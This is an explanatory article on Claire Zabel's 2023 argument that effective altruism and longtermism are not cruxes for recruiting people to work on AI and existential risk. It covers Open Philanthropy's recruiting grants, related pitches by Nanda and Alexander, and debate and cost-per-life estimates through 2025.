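# Claire Zabel's 2023 argument that effective altruism and longtermism are "not a crux" for recruiting people to work on AI risk

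## How people were recruited to work on AI risk before 2023

On 2 June 2023 Claire Zabel published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum called "EA and Longtermism: not a crux for saving the world". She argued that people who recruit others to work on existential risk, especially the risk from advanced AI, should put less effort into first persuading them of effective altruism or longtermism, and more into telling them about the danger itself. She wrote in a personal capacity, but she also led the team at Open Philanthropy that funded much of this recruiting. Nash (2022), in *EA Updates for April 2022*, called Open Philanthropy the largest funder of EA projects in recent years.

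### The terms

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then doing it. The term also refers to the community of people who take part. Its members work on malaria and factory farming as well as on AI. Longtermism is the view that we should give great moral weight to how our choices affect the distant future, including people who will not be born for centuries.

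An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of grave harm on a global scale, including harm from which humanity would recover. Suppose one disaster kills 99% of the world's eight billion people and another kills everyone. The first leaves 80 million survivors, who might rebuild. The second is about 1% worse if you count only the deaths, but vastly worse if you also count everyone who would have lived afterwards.

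The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second. Most people disagree with him. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested a version with 80% in place of 99%. Of the 213 British participants in the control group who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% agreed with Parfit about which difference was greater. The share was 50% in a group that first read a short text about the long-term consequences, and 77% in a group that read about a wonderful future. So people usually need some prompting to see extinction the way longtermists do, but they don't need it to dislike extinction, which 78% of a separate American sample called bad.

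A crux is a belief that would change your conclusion if you changed your mind about it. A programmer might work on AI safety and believe that future generations matter enormously. If she would keep doing the same work without that belief, because she expects AI to endanger people she knows, then longtermism is not a crux for her.

### EA first, AI later

Before 2023, people usually came to work on AI risk in stages. A student joined a university EA group, or read Peter Singer on global poverty, and was drawn to the idea of comparing causes by how much good they do. They then met the arguments that far more people may live in the future than are alive today, and that an existential catastrophe would prevent all of those people from ever living. Finally, they heard the argument that AI was the most likely cause of such a catastrophe. Some people skipped the first stage and arrived through the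 rationalist community, a neighbouring network interested in how to reason well.

The order looks roundabout now, but it made sense when advanced AI seemed remote. If dangerous AI was a problem for 2100, most of its victims were not yet born, so people had to care about future generations to care about the problem. The risk also seemed small, and longtermism gave people a reason to work on it anyway. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, pointed out that on many theories of value even a small cut in existential risk has enormous expected value, meaning its value multiplied by its probability. He gave 10^16 as a conservative estimate of the number of future lives humanity could still have ahead of it. On that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million has an expected gain of 10^16 × 10^-6, or ten billion lives, which is more than everyone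 now alive. If only the present eight billion people count, the same cut saves an expected 8,000 lives. That is still a lot of people, but the work then has to compete with malaria programmes on cost per life saved. For someone who thought the risk both small and distant, longtermism was close to a crux.

### The team that paid for recruiting

Zabel took over Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in this area in early 2019. *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (Zabel, 10 March 2022) lists the team's members as Zabel, Asya Bergal, Bastian Stern and Eli Rose. The team aimed to enlarge and support the pool of people able and motivated to work on longtermist projects, such as reducing existential risk. Other teams at Open Philanthropy funded work on AI and biosecurity directly.

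The money came from Open Philanthropy's "longtermist budget". Zabel reported commitments of about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. By early March 2022 her team had already committed over $65 million for that year, though a few unusually large grants raised the total and some details were not yet settled. She thought suitable people were now scarcer than money. The team therefore spent less time judging whether proposals were good enough and more time creating new programs people could apply to, and it would often pay more to save its own or its grantees' time.

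An Open Philanthropy hiring page from early 2022 named established grantees including 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; the Centre for Effective Altruism; and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the rationalist forum LessWrong. The EA frame also shaped the team's own hiring. The page said good candidates would be "deeply familiar with, and interested in, effective altruism and longtermism", while familiarity with AI safety or biorisk was a plus but not required.

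Zabel's team supported EA groups largely because it believed they produced people who went on to longtermist work. Robinson (2022), in *New Grantmaking Program*, explained that the existing programme judged EA community projects from a longtermist perspective, and announced a separate programme, with at least $10 million for its first year, for EA projects on global health and wellbeing.

Its public call for ideas had the same logic. In July 2021, *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* (Bergal and Zabel 2021) invited applications from anyone who wanted to enlarge the community of people trying to improve the long-term future. Bergal and Zabel hoped EA and longtermism would become ordinary topics of conversation among intellectuals. They wanted programmes for promising people aged 15 to 25, and good podcasts, books, video channels and online courses for large audiences.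 They defended the age range partly with a survey of people already on longtermist career paths.

They also made up examples, including a free two-week summer school in Oxford that would teach longtermism to gifted teenagers. A week in Berkeley would come with a $20,000 scholarship, and applicants would have to write an essay on EA or a related topic. But the examples also included a monthly AI safety workshop for computer science students and an online course on AI safety, neither of which needed any moral philosophy.

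By August 2022 the call had drawn 94 applications, about 24 of them unrelated to EA or longtermism. The team had funded 25 of the other 70, for over $5 million in total, according to Rose (2022), in *[AMA] Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*. Rose listed a few of the funded projects to show their variety: an essay contest on *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk; a summer programme that introduced young debaters to AI, longtermism and utilitarianism; a magazine of ideas from in and around EA; and translations of EA material into Portuguese and Japanese.

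Some people were also recruited directly into AI safety, on a smaller scale, and the team liked this approach. In her March update, Zabel listed outreach specifically about AI safety among the things that could use tens of millions of dollars more if the right people came forward to run it. Her example was AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course run by EA Cambridge, and even this direct kind of recruiting often started inside an EA group.

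### Two attempts to drop the philosophy

In February 2022 Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the AI company Anthropic, criticized the usual sequence. He was something of a counterexample himself, since he worked full-time on AI risk without really considering himself a longtermist. Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, begins with the claims that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that biological risk has at least a 0.1% chance. He thinks either claim is enough to justify most of what EA recommends in practice.

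To support the AI figure, Nanda argues that evolution produced general intelligence in the human brain under awkward constraints, such as a skull that has to fit through the birth canal, so engineers can plausibly do it too, and that nothing limits them to the human level. People find it very hard to specify the right objective for a powerful system. A system with advanced capabilities that makes plans and understands how power works might then have a reason to compete with humanity for power. AI research was less than 70 years old, and Nanda estimated 10 to 30 years for each paradigm, so even if deep learning proved a fad, another approach could produce advanced AI in his lifetime. Because he does not think any of this is obvious, he asks the reader to accept only 1%, although his own estimate was 10 to 20%.

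On biological risk, he points to COVID-19, which had killed about 15 million people, and asks what would have happened if it had had smallpox's 30% fatality rate. Laboratories had tried to breed bird flu that spreads between humans, and not every company that makes DNA to order would refuse to print a smallpox virus. He admits he knows this field less well and finds it harder to see how a pandemic would kill everyone.

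After that, little moral argument is needed. A 1% chance that all eight billion people now alive will die amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance amounts to eight million, without counting future generations. Nanda's advice to recruiters rests on a guess about persuasion. He thinks newcomers will accept only so many strange claims and that each extra one risks losing them, so recruiters should focus on the probability. He would still teach longtermism, but later. He also concedes a drawback. If the first effective altruists had pitched only global poverty, they might never have got as far as AI, and a movement built on his pitch could miss the next big problem in the same way.

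Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, made much the same case two months later. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander (2022) cites Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. (Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did.) He says anyone under about 50 should worry that AI will kill them and everyone they know. He thinks opening instead with the moral worth of people in the year 30,000 is an inefficient way to raise the alarm.

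Alexander then asks whether longtermists and thoughtful short-termists ever disagree about what to do. He has to invent a case where they would, a choice between certainly lifting a billion people out of poverty and removing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is equivalent to saving 100 million lives, so the short-termist has no preference and the longtermist prevents the war. Alexander thinks real choices almost never look like this.

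Whether he is right depends on how much it costs to make extinction less likely, which neither post establishes. Alexander reckons that a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk is worth 7,000 present lives, which good global health charities could save for about $30 million. At that rate, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a good buy at anything below roughly $30 billion. In the comments under Nanda's post, one reader supposed that such a reduction costs $100 billion, and another guessed under $10 billion after only a few hours of thought. The first reader calculated a cost of $1,780 per life, which is better than the $4,500 or so of a malaria programme, but only by counting seven generations. If only people alive now are counted, the cost is $12,500 per life. At that price, the malaria programme is the better buy and longtermism is a crux.

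Nanda had a decent answer for people choosing a career, which was that money is so hard to turn into useful work on these risks that anyone who can do the work should not think like a donor. Zabel's team had come to a similar view of what was scarce. Nanda's argument doesn't settle the question for donors, or for people who aren't sure that their work would lower the risk at all.

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of EA, gave the most substantial reply to Alexander while the first reviews of his own book on longtermism were coming in. He doubted that existential risk was easier to promote than longtermism. "A lot of people just hate the idea of AI risk", he wrote in the comment thread, because they see it as a tech-industry obsession or a doomsday cult. He thought that most existential risk comes from AI, so a pitch about existential risk would inevitably become a pitch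 about AI. He also cited message tests by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which longtermism and existential risk did about equally well with the educated public.

MacAskill's evidence that people disliked the topic of AI risk was thin. It was mostly reactions on Twitter, and none of the messages tested was specifically about AI. Another commenter noticed that two of the three best-performing messages MacAskill quoted were more about threats than about future generations. Appealing to the public is also different from recruiting people. One person replied that anyone who is going to work on AI risk has to accept the arguments about AI eventually, so starting with longtermism only adds a step.

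MacAskill also wanted to promote goals rather than means, because people who sign up for a means have no reason to adjust when the facts change. If AI progress slowed, recruits who had joined only out of fear for their own lives might leave. Others might hear how much AI could do for them personally, decide that the risk was worth taking, and try to speed up AI progress. He ended by suggesting that people promote both ideas and see how well each caught on.

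Zabel wrote the first version of her argument in July 2022, as a memo for a retreat, and much changed before she published it. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out that August and brought longtermism into the mainstream press. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which ended a fund that had planned to give away $100 million that year and badly damaged EA's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the same month and GPT-4 in March 2023.

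## The argument of the 2022 memo and the 2023 post

Zabel published her retreat memo, with light edits, because she kept referring to it and EAs were debating how much of their recruiting should aim at people outside EA. *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023) still reads like a memo to colleagues. She addresses EAs who already put existential risk first, and she spends little time arguing that the risk is real. She calls her proposal a hypothesis, based partly on her experience running her team.

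Zabel warned that parts of the text were out of date and added updates in square brackets. In one, she wrote that AI progress had become much more obvious since 2022 and now seemed to her a stronger consideration than any other change on her list. In another, she wrote that the best counterargument she knew had become somewhat weaker. Overall, she held most of her conclusions more strongly than when she first wrote them.

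Zabel complained that EAs had begun to use "EAs" or "longtermists" as labels for everyone who shared their goals, which was increasingly awkward. For example, a virologist who wants to prevent engineered pandemics but has no opinion about people in the far future doesn't fit either label.

### The reasoning

The argument has four steps:

1. Many EAs who work on existential risk now do so mainly because they think a catastrophe could come soon, and they expect to go on thinking so.
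2. Anyone who accepts that a catastrophe is plausible and near has enough reason to work on preventing it, with or without EA and longtermism.
3. The EA and longtermist frames put off some able people who could do this work.
4. Recruiters should therefore put more of their effort into outreach that starts from the risk.

Nanda and Alexander mostly wanted to spare newcomers the argument about future generations. Zabel also hopes to attract people whose motives are unrelated to EA.

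The post's title comes from Zabel's claim that EA and longtermism are not cruxes, which she makes first about herself. Her priority at work was to help humanity through the arrival of transformative technology, and she no longer needed either to justify it. That is believable, but it doesn't follow that fear for your own life is enough. Suppose one person's career makes the one-in-a-million cut in risk that saves an expected 8,000 people now alive. That person's own chance of survival also rises by only one in a million, and hardly anyone would change jobs for that. So a recruit still has to care about strangers, but doesn't need a theory about how to compare causes or count future people.

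Someone might also have sufficient reason to work on AI risk without longtermism, but not start until a book about the far future inspires her. Whether recruiters should change their approach depends on how people respond, which is an empirical question.

### The people she thought recruiters were missing

Zabel describes the EA frame as asking people to help even beings they feel no attachment to, and the longtermist frame as adding that most of those beings are probably very unlike us. She suspects that some people find this too utilitarian or philosophical, perhaps without realising it, and that others don't share the tastes and way of life that go with it. The word "longtermism" also suggests sustainability and distant problems, which is misleading if the worry is technology that could arrive soon.

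Zabel is thinking of people who might agree with EA ideas but then do something they find more exciting, rather than people who reject EA outright. They are hard to count, and her evidence that recruiters were losing them is that she sometimes saw "hints" of it.

Zabel's team knew much more about the people it had won over than about those who had turned away. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in longtermist work, in a project Zabel managed. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, EA groups, and the works of Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer were among the influences that came out strongly on several measures. But Rose warns that the survey mainly collected success stories and captured very little about people who started towards this work and turned away,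 or who might have started under other conditions. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about how many people the EA route put off, though it is good evidence that the route worked for some.

Zabel also argues by analogy with global health and farm animal welfare, where people with no interest in EA produce much of the value. She would expect such people to be useful on existential risk too. This is a reasonable starting guess, but global health has long had ordinary employers and career ladders, and a nurse can join a vaccination programme without anyone first persuading her that the cause is real.

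### The reversal test

To make her readers less attached to the old sequence, Zabel asks them to imagine waking up in 2023 without their memories and being shown the arguments that an existential catastrophe may be near. She guesses that they wouldn't choose EA and philosophical longtermism as the best way to get other people to work on the problem. The plan would seem too complicated, because it requires newcomers to accept several demanding ideas before the one that matters.

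A hypothetical example shows when Zabel would be right. Suppose strangers have to accept EA, then longtermism, then the danger from AI, and half drop out at each stage, so that one in eight accepts all three. If half of all strangers would accept the argument about AI directly, the direct route persuades four times as many people. But EA may make people readier to take a strange argument seriously. If only one stranger in ten accepts the direct argument, the longer route persuades more people.

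Zabel calls her question a "reversal test", a term Bostrom and Ord (2006) used in a more specific sense. In *The Reversal Test*, they consider someone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad, and ask whether lowering it would be good. If lowering it would be bad too, the person has to explain why the present level is better than slightly higher or lower ones. Few levels can be, so if the person can't explain this, there is reason to suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

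In recruiting, the quantity to vary would be the share of effort spent on EA-first outreach. If that share were, say, 80%, a reader who objected to both 70% and 90% should have some reason to think 80% is about right. This version suits a proposal for a moderate shift better than the story about lost memories does.

Recruiters can often give such a reason. Bostrom and Ord point out that the United States might sensibly keep its old units of measurement, even if the metric system is better, because switching costs so much. Caution can also justify leaving things alone when the possible losses from a change outweigh the possible gains. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors thought. EA recruiters in 2023 had groups, courses and experienced staff that someone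 starting from nothing would lack. People who wake up without their memories have also forgotten that EA outreach had worked. Zabel's question is a good way to catch a habit that nobody has examined lately, but recruiters can't use it to determine which approach will bring in more good people.

### Starting from the risk

She would lead with the message that existential risks may be close, that "you and your loved ones might literally die", and that the things you have valued and worked on all your life might be lost too. She would say that this is because a small group of people is behaving recklessly with technology, and that it is noble to try to prevent it. She thinks the message is true, easier to grasp than the alternatives, and consistent with ordinary morality, as the number of popular stories about saving the world suggests.

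Zabel would have liked someone to try a risk-first approach ten years earlier, but she admits the case would have been much weaker when the risks seemed remote. Since then, AI had overtaken people at many more tasks, and the public knew it. More reputable experts had argued that AI might be hard to align with human intentions. COVID-19 had made a man-made pandemic easier to believe in, and respected institutions had handled it worse than many people expected. She adds that Brexit, Donald Trump's presidency and the war in Ukraine may have got people used to sudden upheavals.

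Zabel cites no polling for these claims. The one about AI is the best supported, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the memo and the post.

### Reasons that don't depend on who gets put off

Some of her other reasons would hold even if EA-first outreach attracted just as many good people. One is honesty, since she finds it "a bit dicey" to invite people into a general inquiry about doing good while feeling fairly confident that they will end up working on existential risk. EA can also look like an accessible way to be a good person, and newcomers may feel let down when they find that parts of it are elitist and far from its roots, whereas "existential risk reduction" is at least a plain label.

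Another reason is conflict inside EA. Someone who studies wild animal suffering wants to talk freely about whether insects are sentient, while someone working on policy in the US government needs to look respectable. Some EAs who work on global health or animal welfare felt that the existential-risk work was hurting their reputations and taking over EA conferences. Zabel thought separate brands might be more considerate to them. She credits Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, with the related point that in a group that shares several causes, it is awkward to argue aggressively that one of them matters far more than the rest.

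She also doubted that the EA-first approach would last. If people came to expect transformative AI very soon and more prominent figures warned about its risks, a recruiter who opened with EA would start to seem out of touch.

### Why she distrusted her readers' judgment

Zabel expected her readers, and herself, to overrate the EA and longtermist frames. Most of them had come to AI risk through those frames and so thought of them first, and people tend to assume that what convinced them will convince others. They were also in the habit of using the existing frames. EA outreach probably attracted people whom existing EAs enjoyed being around, and she reminded readers that the aim was to solve the problem, not to "vibe with the best". Many of them had friends and employees who were attached to EA, which made it socially harder to move away from it. Someone who had gained status by being good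 at philosophy might unconsciously resist a frame in which philosophy counted for less.

All of this is plausible, but she offers no evidence for it. It gives readers a reason to be less sure of their preference for EA-first outreach, though that outreach might still be better. The same biases can also push people towards her view. A person who thinks about AI risk all day will find the direct argument vivid, and may overestimate how persuasive strangers find it.

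### How far she wanted to go

Zabel therefore asked for only a "medium-sized reallocation" of recruiting effort for a few years. She wanted to keep the EA route strong because she expected it to continue to appeal to many excellent people. She thought people were stretching the terms "EA" and "longtermism" somewhat too far, but should keep using both where they fit.

Within those limits she wanted many experiments, including new organisations and groups, courses, books, videos, retreats, and one-to-one conversations about existential risk. She was unsure about building a separate community with its own central institutions, such as an "Existential Risk Forum". A second forum would compete with the EA Forum for readers, because people go to a forum where others already are, whereas a second introductory course needn't harm the first.

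She favoured a broad frame that combined existential risk, transformative technology and the "most important century" hypothesis. The last comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, whose *The "most important century" blog post series* argues that advanced AI could speed up science and technology so much that this century shapes a civilisation spread across the galaxy. He considers the century important partly because people alive now could affect huge numbers of future people. A course built around his series would therefore teach a good deal of longtermism, whatever the course was called.

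Some people had told Zabel that even existential risk was an unnatural category, and that it would be better to recruit directly into AI safety or biosecurity. She agreed, as she had in her March 2022 update, that some recruiting should be done this way. But she still thought a broader label was useful for introducing background ideas, such as transformative technology and the difference between an existential risk and a global catastrophic risk.

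### Her own counterarguments

One objection is that EAs remain very unsure which strategies are best, so they should teach people to keep looking for the truth rather than sell them the current answer. Zabel accepts the uncertainty but replies that EAs are unlikely to change their minds so much that transformative technology arriving soon stops being a plausible reason to focus on existential risk.

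Another reason to recruit through EA is that it is easier to like. Its work to help the world's poorest people can make existential risk seem less strange by association. Zabel thought this advantage had shrunk a lot over the previous year and had perhaps disappeared. She also thought that relying on goodwill from global health work could be unfair to the people who had earned it.

A objection that is harder to dismiss came from people who told Zabel they particularly wanted those around transformative technology to be altruistic and to care about the whole world. She agrees that preventing existential catastrophe might not always be the way to do the most good. Her example is digital minds, AI systems whose wellbeing might matter morally. From an EA point of view, their welfare might turn out to matter more than reducing the risk of misaligned AI, and the two aims might conflict. A recruit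 who cared only about human survival would then be less help than an equally able one who shared EA values. Zabel judges that this doesn't outweigh the case for more risk-first outreach, but she doesn't explain how she weighed it.

Zabel thought the strongest counterargument was that she knew relatively few people working full-time on existential risk from AI or biosecurity who had come in through the risk frame alone. A surprisingly large share had come from EA, and many others from the rationalist community. Some of this is to be expected because past outreach emphasized EA, but Zabel says EA's share surprised her even after she allowed for that. She gives no figures for recruits or outreach effort, and her only direct reply is a bracketed note that the problem seemed smaller in 2023 than in 2022.

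## Objections, support and replies, 2023 to 2025

Several commenters on Zabel's post in June 2023 agreed with her. Karthik Tadepalli thought her point was obvious, was puzzled that it had changed EA outreach so little, and guessed that inertia was the reason. Ollie Base, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, also thought she was basically right, but he argued with her partly on principle, because people who want money from EA funders have a reason to keep quiet when they disagree with them.

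### Commitment and changing course

Base asked what would have happened if EAs had settled on a pitch in the early 2010s. They might have stopped explaining their principles and just told people to earn money to give away because good charities are very effective. He thought EA might then have taken much longer to reach AI risk, which is close to the drawback Nanda had conceded. Base partly answered his own objection by noting that EA's priorities hadn't changed much recently, and he found Zabel convincing when she said they would probably stay the same. She also wanted to keep the EA route strong so that some people would still be looking for the next big problem.

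Jelle Donders applied the same worry to individuals. Someone who wants to work on the most important problem will leave AI risk if it stops being the most important, but someone who came only for AI risk doesn't have that reason to leave. Donders also feared that a group with little contact with other causes could become dogmatic, even cult-like.

Nick Laing doubted that people recruited on AI risk alone would stay. He argued that lasting movements, such as religions, socialism and the civil rights movement, rest on a rich philosophy, and that people who hear only that everyone might die will nod, perhaps like a post on Instagram, and carry on as before. But he chose examples that fit his argument. Campaigns against drink-driving have lasted for decades on little more than a dislike of the harm. Laing admitted he could easily be wrong, and suggested that someone test his view by starting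 a group against existential risk without drawing on EAs.

Vanessa Kosoy was a counterexample to both of them. She had made reducing AI risk her life's mission, but she wasn't a longtermist and wasn't sure she was even an effective altruist. She cared far more about herself and the people around her than about strangers, and her main argument for preventing AI risk was that otherwise "we are all going to die". She also hoped to recruit people, and would accept talented people who didn't care about AI risk if they found the mathematics interesting. Her example doesn't show how common such commitment is. Researchers who join for the mathematics may also continue with it after it stops being useful, as Donders feared, unless the team's leader is paying attention.

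There is a little survey evidence on whether contact with EA makes people better at AI safety work. For the Meta Coordination Forum 2023, a meeting about EA community-building, Justen, Base and Li surveyed AI safety experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research. The organisers sent questions to 54 people, and 19 answered. A majority agreed that most EA-branded organisations should drop the brand if they want to contribute to AI safety. A majority also thought that engaging with EA, for example through its conferences or student groups, generally improves people's AI safety work. They credited EA with good reasoning habits and sensible priorities, but some thought it made the field look like a cult or drew promising researchers into abstract, unproductive work.

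Respondents saw a modest benefit. The 14 who rated EA's effect on work gave it an average of 4.9, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Thirteen rated how non-EAs in AI safety view EA. Their average was 4.0, and favourable and unfavourable answers balanced out, so 4 was presumably the neutral point. Justen and colleagues warn that their respondents are really the experts whom experienced staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism know well, and that such staff are less likely to know anyone who thinks EA makes the work worse. This weakens the result about people's work but strengthens the result about the brand, because even people on good terms with EA wanted organisations to drop the name.

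Respondents who worked on governance agreed most strongly that AI safety should include many more people who are not into EA, as global health and animal welfare already do. Technical researchers agreed less strongly. A majority of all respondents wanted separate EA and AI safety student groups at the top 20 universities, but they were unsure about doing the same at the top 100.

People were still arguing in 2025 about who does the best work. In *All of calebp's Comments + Replies*, calebp, who helps run a fund for longtermist projects, said that almost all the top contributors to making advanced AI go well seemed to have EA-type values. calebp's examples included Nanda, who had wanted to take longtermism out of the pitch. calebp also acknowledged knowing a lot of EAs. Another commenter pointed out that if "top contributors" means people at safety institutes, this is unsurprising, since EAs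 had been steering each other into those institutes for years.

cb, who works on AI grants at Open Philanthropy but posts in a personal capacity, remembered the AI safety group at her university as far more serious and alive than the EA group. When calebp asked who had led it, she said that people with EA values or connections had, at least at first. In 2022, she added, almost everyone who thought about AI safety had heard of it through EA or the rationalists. Her story suits both sides, since EA supplied the founders and a group about AI then became the more exciting one to join. She put the chance that talk of longtermism had driven away a good number of capable, less philosophical people at roughly 10 to 40%.

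### What to call the danger

David Nash wanted to go further than Zabel. He thought that more people care about AI safety or biosecurity than about existential risk in general, especially senior professionals who already work in those fields. Jaime Sevilla, who leads the research group Epoch AI, thought the term "existential risk" had unnecessary associations and preferred to talk about global catastrophic risk and ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He was drawing on *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, in which Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism. They add that democratic governments couldn't use the longtermist argument, because it implies reducing existential risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

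A commenter called Arepo made a more damaging complaint about the label. Zabel, Nanda and Alexander all recruit with the message that you and everyone you love might die. Arepo said recruits then find that the movement cares about AI and occasionally about pandemics that would kill everyone, but not about nuclear war, runaway climate change or other events that "only kill 90% of people".

People's reasons for working on a disaster can change which one they should choose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one disaster has a 1% chance of killing everyone and another has a 10% chance of killing half of humanity, after which the survivors rebuild. A woman who is afraid for her own life faces a 1% risk from the first and a 5% risk from the second, so she should want to work on the second, while a longtermist would want her to work on the first. Kosoy said that by her own values, a disaster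 that killed 99.99% of people would be about as bad as one that killed everyone.

How often the two motives conflict depends on how likely survivable disasters are. In a later thread, the commenter titotal found it easy to imagine a virus that kills half the world, but hard to imagine one that also reaches every bunker and remote village. Pablo replied that a few thousand survivors would be vulnerable to other threats for a long time, so a virus might end humanity's prospects without killing everyone. For AI, the conflict is smaller if you expect a hostile system to kill either everyone or nobody. Arepo suggested either working on the lesser catastrophes too or being explicit about which causes the movement prioritises. Zabel did want introductory courses to explain the difference between existential and global catastrophic risks, so her recruits would eventually learn about it, though some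 might feel they should have been told sooner.

### Barnes's case against the shift

The most thorough criticism came on 27 November 2023, when Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, said he was mildly against a shift from longtermism to global catastrophic risks that he had noticed over about six months. His examples included Zabel's post, a new name for her team, and a new fund called "Risk and Resilience" at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more to effective charities. The Longtermism Fund had also become the Emerging Challenges Fund. Barnes guessed that worries about longtermism's public image explained almost all of this. He expected the change to bring more people and money to work on these risks, which he welcomed, but he thought it had downsides.

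One drawback is that people who think only about catastrophes will mostly miss Parfit's distinction between losing 99% of humanity and losing all of it. They may also forget to ask how good the future will be. If humanity survives but achieves only 1% of its potential, achieving the rest would be worth 99 times as much as preventing extinction was. For someone concerned mainly with suffering, survival could even be bad, for example if factory farming continued forever. People who have heard only about catastrophes also have little reason to work on other longtermist projects, such as reforming institutions or saving money for philanthropists to spend much later.

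Barnes also doubted that reducing these risks was the best way to help those alive now. He suspected that relieving farmed animals' suffering did more good, though he hadn't calculated this. If he was right and longtermism turned out to be false, impartial altruists ought to switch to causes like animal welfare, but recruits who had never learned to compare causes wouldn't.

His last objection was about honesty. He thought it was probably wrong to persuade people to do something for one reason without telling them you want them to do it for another. He also found it disorienting that EAs had promoted longtermism so loudly around MacAskill's book and then all but disowned the word, with hardly anyone admitting it or explaining why.

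Kosoy objected that the phrase "PR concerns" makes it sound as if everyone doing the work is a longtermist and the new label is for outsiders. She was doing the work and was not a longtermist. Barnes said that an impartial donor with almost no belief in longtermism would do more good by giving to AI safety than to global health or animals. She added that people who care mainly about their own group also have a reason to give, since a disaster that kills most people will kill most of that group. Ian David Moss had reached a similar conclusion from rough calculations at the Effective Institutions Project, even when counting only the next ten years, but he had not yet compared catastrophic risks with animal welfare.

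Zabel thought several of the drawbacks Barnes raised deserved a lot of weight, but said her own reasons were mostly not about public relations. She had circulated a draft in the summer of 2022, when outreach workers were often actually concerned with AI or other catastrophic risks but habitually used terms that described those concerns less well. Since then, she had come to expect advanced AI sooner, which had moved her substantially towards "GCR" and away from "longtermism". The draft predates the FTX collapse, so the collapse can't have been her original motive. She may still have cared how the words sound, since she openly worries in the post about people who find EA off-putting, but a label can both appeal to more people and describe the work better.

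Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, found longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see people move away from it. His organisation had renamed one of its cause areas from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks", and he said that arguments in several of the posts Barnes had linked, including Zabel's, were a large part of the motivation. He said the staff also wanted a category that donors could support for different reasons, and that public relations was not behind the change. They would still recommend projects that make sense only to longtermists. Giving What We Can had also stopped managing the Longtermism Fund's communications so that it could evaluate the fund's grantmaking more independently.

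The honesty charge doesn't fit Zabel very well, because she published her reasons and says that the danger motivates her. It fits better when a longtermist warns people about their own deaths and then ignores most of the ways a catastrophe could kill them. For this reason, Arepo thought the earlier pitches were more dishonest than a shift towards lesser catastrophes. Arepo welcomed any real shift of that kind, but read Zabel as wanting to change the presentation rather than the work. JBentham, a commenter on Zabel's post, had already suggested a reasonable standard: recruiters can appeal to motives they don't share if they are open about their own.

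Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, offered Barnes a different reason for people who care only about those alive today. If AI goes well, it might make their lives more than a thousand times better, so they could lose far more than their present lives. He conceded that on some versions of this view, speeding up AI might look better than making it safer. MacAskill had warned Alexander about such recruits in 2022. Roughly 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Someone who cares only about present lives and expects safe AI to end nearly all of those deaths could accept up to 0.75 percentage points of extra extinction risk to get it a year sooner, a trade that would appall a longtermist.

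### What it costs to save a life

In 2025, cb argued that EAs should talk less about longtermism, partly because work on existential risk doesn't need it. Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who wrote the paper on government spending with Carl Shulman, disagreed. He thought concern for future people is a crux, because without it, money does more good in global health or animal welfare. In the more optimistic of his calculations with Shulman, saving a present person's life by reducing existential risk costs about $9,000, which would save about two people from malaria.

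Another commenter thought this was clearly wrong and imagined a Manhattan Project for AI safety, costing $26 billion in today's money, that cut existential risk by one percentage point. Dividing the cost by the expected number of lives saved gives:

$26 billion ÷ (0.01 × 8 billion) = $325

That is far cheaper than any malaria charity. But the estimate depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, as do the guesses under Nanda's post. At Thornley's $9,000 a life, $26 billion would reduce the risk by only about 0.036 percentage points. The same spending would have to reduce it by about 0.07 points to match a malaria charity that saves a life for $4,500.

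Nobody has good evidence about which figure is more accurate. cb called Thornley's estimate of the risk reduction "pretty vibes-based", and Thornley agreed that any such estimate has to be a little vibes-based. The one percentage point in the reply was an assumption.

Even if Thornley is right about the cost, a little concern for the future would change the answer. Counting eight billion future people as well as the eight billion alive now would halve his figure to $4,500, the same as for malaria prevention. Thornley himself said that whether longtermism is a crux depends on what you mean by "long". cb thought that hardly anyone gives future people no weight, and that the realistic alternative to longtermism is to discount the future somewhat.

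Thornley's view also fits his paper. A rich government will often pay millions of dollars to save one of its citizens, so it should be willing to pay $9,000. A donor who can send the money anywhere has to compare that figure with the lowest cost of saving a life anywhere. As Nanda had argued, someone choosing a career needn't think like a donor, so longtermism may not be a crux for that person even if Thornley is right about donations.

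Longtermism matters much more for deciding which projects to fund than for recruiting people. cb relayed Max Nadeau's remark that longtermism is clearly not a crux for supporting work on global catastrophic risks, but is clearly important to how Open Philanthropy weighs existential risks against catastrophes that humanity would survive.

### Tests of the message

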